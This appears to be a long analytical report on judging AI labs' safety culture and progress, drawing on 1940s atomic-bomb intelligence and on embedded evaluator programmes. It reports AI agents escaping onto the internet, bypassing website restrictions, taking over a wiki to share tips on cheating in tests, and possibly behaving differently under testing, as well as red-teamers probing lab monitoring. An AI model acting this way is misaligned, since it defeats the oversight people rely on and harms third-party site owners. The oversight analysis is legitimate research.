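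People can cite each of these events as evidence of either a good or a poor safety culture at OpenAI.

| Event | As a sign of poor culture | As a sign of good culture |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Staff saw warning signs in May, and the monitors were off | OpenAI came forward two days after its own alert and let outsiders read the transcripts |
| August pause | It followed a public scandal, and Astra was on sale within weeks | OpenAI stopped valuable work and kept its largest run on hold |
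| September pause | The automatic stop failed two months after the first escape | Staff got an alert within minutes, and OpenAI abandoned the run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had trained a model that was less honest than the last one | OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own test results |

The shelved model is probably the best evidence of good culture here, because OpenAI could have released it without anyone outside learning of the two test results. The August pause is weaker evidence, since a careless lab in the middle of a scandal might well have paused too. Even a lab that cared only about keeping its staff had a reason to pause. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have followed without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

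None of these decisions delayed OpenAI very much. The two pauses totaled about 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, which it didn't, OpenAI would have lost about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the usual 14 points a year. The hold on the largest run may have set it back more. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited several weeks longer than planned for a better model, and they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

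The May incident is stronger evidence against OpenAI's safety culture than the break-in itself. Any lab could be breached through unknown software flaws, but some OpenAI staff had already seen agents on the internet without permission, and the warning took almost eight weeks to reach people who understood it. Together, the events suggest that OpenAI acts seriously once its leaders recognise a danger but is slow to recognise one, and that delay could be the main problem in a late-stage race.

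### When candour looks like carelessness

OpenAI looks worse than some competitors partly because it has disclosed more. An expert told Scientific American that other companies may have been less forthcoming. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants labs to log them systematically.

Counts of published incidents can make a careful lab look more dangerous than a careless one. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful lab has five serious incidents a year, notices all of them and publishes four, while a careless lab has fifteen, notices ten and publishes two. Judged by published incidents, the careful lab would look twice as dangerous.

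OpenAI itself has not been fully candid. Its agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) reported that when this became public in September, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of it. The company considered the incident similar to ones it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes the same facts as concealment. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

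OpenAI is right that no industry standard exists, but that doesn't excuse much, because a company that has broken into somebody else's website can tell the owner without one. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed are right about why they lost their jobs, that would also count against its openness.

### Anthropic's disputed record

People disagree about Anthropic in much the same way. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a critic who campaigns for AI safety laws, listed actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concern for safety. Amodei replied with his own list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both lists.

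Amodei lists things Anthropic did that were good for safety and bad for business. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky. It put very strict biology filters on its models, delayed Mythos, clashed with the Pentagon and refused to sell to companies based in China. It also pledged 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

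Calvin's most serious charge is that Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally. He adds that a second, weaker framework sets no binding rules for models Anthropic uses only internally. He also objects to a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

He also complains about Anthropic's security incidents. During tests, its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that explanation. This may be the most revealing of his complaints for judging safety culture, because it shows how the company first explained its own failure.

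Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and the company's large chip deals as ordinary business. More broadly, he argues for what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry and has much more influence when it is at the frontier.

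He may be right, but the argument does little to help a rival judge Anthropic. A company following this strategy would buy as many chips as it could and automate its research as fast as possible, but so would a company that only wanted to win. Those actions have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so only the sacrifices help distinguish the two companies. Some of the sacrifices are ambiguous too, since a state law also binds Anthropic's competitors.

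The abandoned promise can support either view. The Index's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The timing supports their concern. Anthropic dropped the promise in February, shortly before it had its most powerful models and before anything had forced it to pause, which is some evidence of how it behaves as pressure rises. But in November, with no such promise in force, it delayed a training run by six weeks and paused general releases. A rival that had judged Anthropic by its written policy would have wrongly expected less caution after February.

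Pauses are hard to compare between labs. In August, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reversed roles. OpenAI stopped some work, while Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic may have had better safeguards and less need to stop, or it may have been overconfident. A lab that pauses is also admitting that its earlier precautions were not good enough.

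### The interested judge

A lab's competitors have the strongest reason to study its safety culture, but they also gain from finding it poor. That finding frees a competitor from any promise to stand down, and can help it attract customers, recruits and sympathetic regulators. A competitor's criticism may still be true, but the competitor would probably make it even if it were false.

Praise for a lab's safety culture is stronger evidence when it comes from people with a reason to criticize the lab. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and published the finding that o3 behaved well, which did not help Anthropic's own sales. Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI board members who dismissed Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. She called the August pause a positive sign, and her history with the company makes that more persuasive than the same words from an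 investor.

Staff who move between labs know things that no outside rater can learn, such as which warnings managers ignored and who could actually stop a training run. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and many more have joined since, but they are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. Suppose a tenth of a lab's employees think its culture is dangerous, and they are five times as likely to leave as the rest. They would make up about 36 percent of those who leave, so a rival that hired these people would hear the complaint more than three times as often as it would inside the lab.

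Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2026, when the company did not monitor its hacking tests, might not know that it changed this in August. A rival would do better to ask former employees for specific facts that others could check, such as who received a warning and what happened next, than for their opinion of the company.

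## How accurate past judgements of rivals have been

Nobody can properly score a judgement that a lab is close to transformative AI until some lab gets there. But some judgements of how close rivals were to other breakthroughs are old enough to check. Writers on AI races often cite two from the 1940s, when American officials overestimated how close Germany was to an atomic bomb and then underestimated how close the Soviet Union was.

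### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the University of Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have their own. According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had seen no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues and might have started sooner.

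The assumption was reasonable, because scientists in Germany had discovered fission and had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet. But the warning also served the interests of Compton, who wanted the government to speed up his own work.

Compton badly overestimated Germany's commitment to building a bomb. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort for which they lacked the resources, and they kept only a modest reactor programme. They made the opposite mistake about the Americans, whom they thought extremely unlikely to succeed.

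By the end of 1943, British intelligence had worked out that Germany's nuclear programme was not on course to produce a bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher. They could also track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret crash programme, and they saw no construction on the scale a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, was not convinced. He wrote in January 1944 that reports of German raw materials and of early scientific interest "must be explained away before we can safely disregard" a German weapon.

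The Allies settled the matter by sending the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe behind their armies. The team tested river water for radioactivity, questioned scientists and searched laboratories. After it found a trove of papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945, more than a year after the British had reached the right answer.

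Groves had good reason to be careful, since a mistake could have led to the destruction of an Allied city. But by his standard, a failure to find evidence of a bomb would always be weak evidence that there wasn't one. A lab that judged its rivals this way would have to treat almost any well-equipped rival as close to transformative AI until somebody had inspected it.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In October 1946, CIA analysts had expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, less than 14 months before the test, they were giving mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. According to Burr (2009), the analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the estimates became more precise but less accurate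 over time.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviet Union seemed to have no rich ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviets could produce, and American experience to estimate how long the rest of the work would take. But the Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals. They also knew that a bomb could work, and they had help from German scientists and from spies in the American project. By Burr's account, the spies saved them a year or two.

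Some of the intelligence suggested slow Soviet progress. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reports that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

Better evidence had already arrived from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory there had started making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, roughly a hundred times the American rate of production. Nothing else required so much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

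Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. This was far more than the known ore could supply, and the analysts trusted the ore estimate instead. They concluded in June 1947 that the programme was too big for its uranium and was not going well. Steury suggests that many of them, as scientists used to hard data, may have been uncomfortable with reports from secret sources, while a CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris.

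A shortage of something essential rules out a rival only if the observer has measured the supply well. The CIA measured the Soviet supply poorly, and it kept its estimate even when direct evidence of how much the Soviets were using contradicted it. Similarly, if a lab thought to have few chips releases a surprisingly good model, its competitors should consider that they may have miscounted the chips.

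The analysts could also follow the wrong input. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that a 1951 CIA working paper described Soviet heavy water production in detail. But the CIA did not know that the Soviets had decided to make their plutonium in a graphite reactor instead.

On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska with special filters picked up radioactive debris. The American detection system had already produced 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, so officials did not rely on one flight. More flights, rainwater samples and analyses by several laboratories convinced them, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The debris proved that the Soviets had tested a bomb, but this kind of evidence is available only after a test.

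Afterwards the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", counting from mid-1950, the earliest date it had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the date the agency had thought most probable, mid-1953, which made the error almost four years. If the agency had given a probability for each year, it would have been harder for it to choose how its error was measured.

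### DeepSeek's two surprises

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

Little about DeepSeek had been secret. Its cheap V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. It previewed a reasoning model in November, and in December it published V3, the model R1 was built on, with a detailed technical report. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable lab in China for over a year. He said so only after R1 appeared, while he was arguing for stricter export controls, so his claim is weaker evidence of foresight than a dated forecast. It is still plausible, because anyone in the industry could have read DeepSeek's papers and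 tried its models.

R1's capability and cost both surprised people, and the surprise about capability was better founded. Epoch AI scores R1 at about 139 on its Capabilities Index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137, released in September 2024) and o1 (143, released that December). R1 passed o1-mini a little over four months after o1-mini's release. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. So R1 arrived a few months sooner than past gaps would have suggested. Interconnects attributes this to how quickly DeepSeek turned to reasoning models, which it released before many American companies did.

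DeepSeek's low costs surprised people largely because of a bad comparison. The company reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on everything, including chips, salaries and failed experiments. Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that is six to 12 months old should cost between a half and a quarter as much as the original did.

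V3 may have done better than that. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about an eighth of the compute Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier, but labels the Claude figure speculative. An eighth is still far more than the thousandth that some of the comparisons implied.

Export controls probably contributed to the surprise in Washington. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which gave people reason to expect Chinese labs to fall behind. The CIA had made a similar inference from restrictions on uranium and equipment. Amodei said the controls could never have stopped DeepSeek from getting a few tens of thousands of chips and were meant to prevent much larger purchases. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000.

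### How many months behind is China?

Since then, the gap between American and Chinese models has become the most closely measured lead in AI, but the measurements still differ. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It applied much the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index to 16 benchmarks and found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

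On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. Two software engineering tests show how this can happen. V4 scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified, close to the 81 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private so that labs can't train their models towards it, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results.

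On 16 July another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's eight-month lead might have disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated the gap in several ways within days of the release:

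| Question | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago did American models reach K3's level? | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| How long ago did American models reach K3's level? | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| How long will Chinese models take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement? | Trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 11 months (90 percent range 8.7–14.4) |

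These figures are for the same model in the same month. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which K3 is unusually good at. The last row is larger because it gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. When the leader speeds up, that time becomes longer than the time since the leader was at the follower's level.

The last row also includes Mythos, which most rankings left out. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but RANE (2026) points out that this ranking excluded Mythos, which was unreleased. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward gap to more than 12 months. Scaling01 also thinks American labs test their models much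 more thoroughly for safety than Chinese labs do, which could add another month to the true gap.

In some fields K3 was much further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American governments, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks about weaknesses in browser software, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

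A gap in percent can't be compared with these figures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found the performance gap for Chinese models had narrowed from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. Six percent might be a few weeks of progress on an easy test and most of a year on a hard one. The time that a gap in points represents also depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. Eight points of progress would normally take nearly seven months, but the frontier has recently been moving faster.

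By late November the mood had changed again, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Part of such a swing is automatic, because a backward-looking measure of the gap grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. By scaling01's method, K3 alone would have gone from about five months behind in July to about nine by the end of November, even if Moonshot's researchers had kept pace with their American competitors throughout.

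The current gap may be the wrong figure for a lab deciding whether it can safely slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it would be more useful to know what the gap would become if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs get some of their capability from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. A follower that depends on the leader's models would also slow down if the leader stopped improving them.

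### A small scorecard

Six of the judgements from the 1940s named a date or a clear outcome. They include a British intelligence forecast of the Soviet bomb, reported by Steury, and one by Groves, reported in War on the Rocks.

| Judgement | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, 1942: German bombs could fall in 1943 | No German bomb | Rival thought too close |
| German officials, 1942: American success very unlikely | First American test in July 1945 | Rival thought too far away |
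| British intelligence, late 1943: the German programme is going nowhere | Correct | None |
| Groves, about 1945: a Soviet bomb in 20 years | August 1949 | About 16 years too late |
| CIA, 1948: a Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost 4 years too late |
| British intelligence, after the war: a Soviet bomb by January 1951 | August 1949 | About 16 months too late |

One of the six judgements was right, one overestimated how close the rival was, and four underestimated it. These six aren't a fair sample, because historians write more about intelligence failures than successes. The last three errors also share a cause if Groves, like the others, relied on the Soviets lacking uranium.

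Far fewer forecasts about AI can be checked against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Without them, nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Prediction markets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month resolve quickly, but they usually depend on a public leaderboard, so a trader can do well by guessing release dates without knowing which company has the best internal model.

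Some better tests are due soon. From the trends in July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from early November to late February, and that Z.ai would do so about a week later. A lab could build its own record the same way. Its analysts could write down a range for the score of each major rival model before its release, and after a dozen releases the lab would know how far to trust their forecasts.

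### Patterns and exceptions

A rival's motives are sometimes easier to judge than its progress and sometimes harder. In the late 1940s, the CIA's analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, however menacing its moves looked, and Steury reports that later research has vindicated them. During the Second World War, the Allies knew fairly well what German physicists were capable of, but wrongly assumed that the German government wanted a bomb as badly as their own governments did. A lab could make the same mistake about a rival that has the chips and the staff to automate its research but has decided to wait.

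The physical evidence that settled both nuclear disputes came too late to help anyone plan. The calcium from Bitterfeld was also physical evidence, and it arrived more than two and a half years before the Soviet test, but analysts could explain it away, which they could not do with fresh fission products on a filter. In AI, the closest equivalent to the filter evidence is a downloadable model, since anybody can test it. But experts can have access to the same model and still disagree about how far behind it is, as they did with K3.

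Fear seems to have made Compton overestimate Germany, and it gave Groves a reason to keep doubting the British. But Americans also feared the Soviet Union, and nearly all of them thought its bomb was further off than it was. Truman reportedly thought the Soviets would never build one. Groves erred in both directions within about two years, and his interests may explain his errors better than his fears do. In 1944, uncertainty about Germany justified the urgency of his project, and after the war, confidence in a long American monopoly reflected well on it.

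## Ways to verify a lab's progress and safety

The Allies found out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb by sending people to investigate. AI companies have begun voluntarily letting outsiders inspect their work, which could leave rivals less reliant on guesses from cooling towers, benchmark scores and rumours. So far, most of these outsiders check how safely a lab works, and few measure how close it is to transformative AI. Rivals also learn only what the lab allows the outsiders to publish.

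The main options run roughly from the least access to the most:

| Method | Could it establish closeness? | Could it establish safety conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that a lab publishes | Weakly, since the lab chooses the facts | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Outside tests of finished models | Shows the least a lab can do, not the most | Shows how a model behaves, but little about the company |
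| Legally required reports | Possibly, but the most useful ones are confidential | Partly, through incident reports |
| Auditors | Only if the audit covers capability | Shows whether a lab follows its own rules |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the lab lets them study it and publish the answer | Yes, better than any other method here |
| Data centre inspections and checks built into chips | Shows how much computing a lab does, but not what it gets from it | Shows only whether it keeps to agreed limits |

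### Published reports and finished models

A lab's public report can mislead without being false. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but the company was less sure of this in private. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the previous report's conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

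Testing a model before its release lets outsiders check it for themselves. OpenAI has let independent organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, hacking, planning laboratory work, and completing long tasks without human help.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. And a model may notice that somebody is testing it and behave differently. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

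These tests help outsiders judge how close a lab is to transformative AI mainly by giving them results sooner. If evaluators get a model a month before customers do, they can measure its abilities a month earlier, but the lab may already be training a better model.

### Reports and audits in law

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with the largest companies.

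| Rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of risks from internal models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year |
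| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntarily form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

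A rival would learn the most about a lab's capabilities from the risk summaries that California requires, if it could read them. Large developers must send the state, by default every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer can hardly assess that risk without considering what its unreleased models can do. But the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so a competitor won't see them.

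The other duties reveal less. Safety frameworks describe what a lab plans to do at each level of danger but not which level it has reached. Incident reports can reveal a capability by accident, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make their published reports somewhat more credible.

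*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI, explains that SB 315 requires the auditor to judge whether the developer complies with the act. A lab could pass this audit whether it was a month or ten years from AGI.

The White House Accord's auditors may learn more, but their task is still vague. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the December deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so a company may have to hire its auditor before it knows what standards the auditor will apply. (The Accord's name is no evidence that anybody is close to superintelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the Trump administration uses "super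 intelligence" as its term for AI in general.)

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab, as inspectors already do in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. In AI, the practice is less than a year old. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab.

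They count the investigation of the Hugging Face incident as the second, although the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, METR published the results of another visit to OpenAI. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring, and they too found new weaknesses.

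These visits were short and addressed narrow questions. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Six days later, the company named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to do this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

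On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The six-person METR team worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

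Outside reviewers' right to publish their findings about a lab has changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and it redacted nothing. For METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published 16 days later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

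METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up is the closest thing yet to an outside measurement of how near a lab is to transformative AI. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A rival would therefore rely on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic had partly selected, which is still much better than relying on Anthropic's own judgement.

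Who pays the evaluator also affects how far a rival should trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny. Accenture, however, will be paid by Anthropic. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks money from a common pool or from government would be better. Anthropic also thinks an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation business may not be, and other labs will watch how it treats Anthropic before deciding whether to hire it.

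### GovAI's seven questions

Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap with seven questions that a lab and its evaluators must answer.

| Question | Range of options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, alignment of models | All three at a minimum |
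| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the lab chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Always there, with special investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
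| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the board, and later government |

For a stand-down commitment, the most important recommendation is that evaluators stay continuously. A lab that invites evaluators for six weeks can choose six weeks when there is little to see, perhaps just before its next large model finishes training. Evaluators who are always there will at least know that the model exists.

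Charnock and colleagues want labs to be able to redact sensitive facts but not merely embarrassing ones, and want evaluators to say when a redaction affects their conclusions. They also want labs to explain any refusal to share information.

The three recommended subjects don't include capability or the pace of progress. That is reasonable for a paper about the risks of using AI inside a lab, but evaluators could follow all seven recommendations without telling a rival anything about how close the lab is to transformative AI. Charnock and colleagues do mention that embedded evaluators could later check whether labs are keeping to an agreed pace.

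### OpenAI's four assessors

In response to Anthropic's commitment, Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first agreements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

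Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

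The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the team can disclose that.

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the model at various stages of training. The second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring again, though METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on it.

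Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings as it progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest visit, six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down, but it may not publish any results about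 internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

Transluce also wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. She said talking to staff matters because "they tell you what you're missing". Apollo Research's team has a list of approved employees and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

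OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he takes the lack of any mention of Altman's pledge as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

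The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. A lack of industry standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why an assessor with "employee-like" access can't read what employees write. The list of approved people is especially awkward because the company recently dismissed METR's main contact there, who says it was over how he communicated with METR. Employees on the list know they may talk, but everyone else now has a reason to keep quiet.

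Even so, the right to disclose refusals is valuable. If Transluce reports that OpenAI granted nine of its ten requests, a rival can learn something from the one refused. A careless lab would find it harder to accept these terms than to publish another safety policy.

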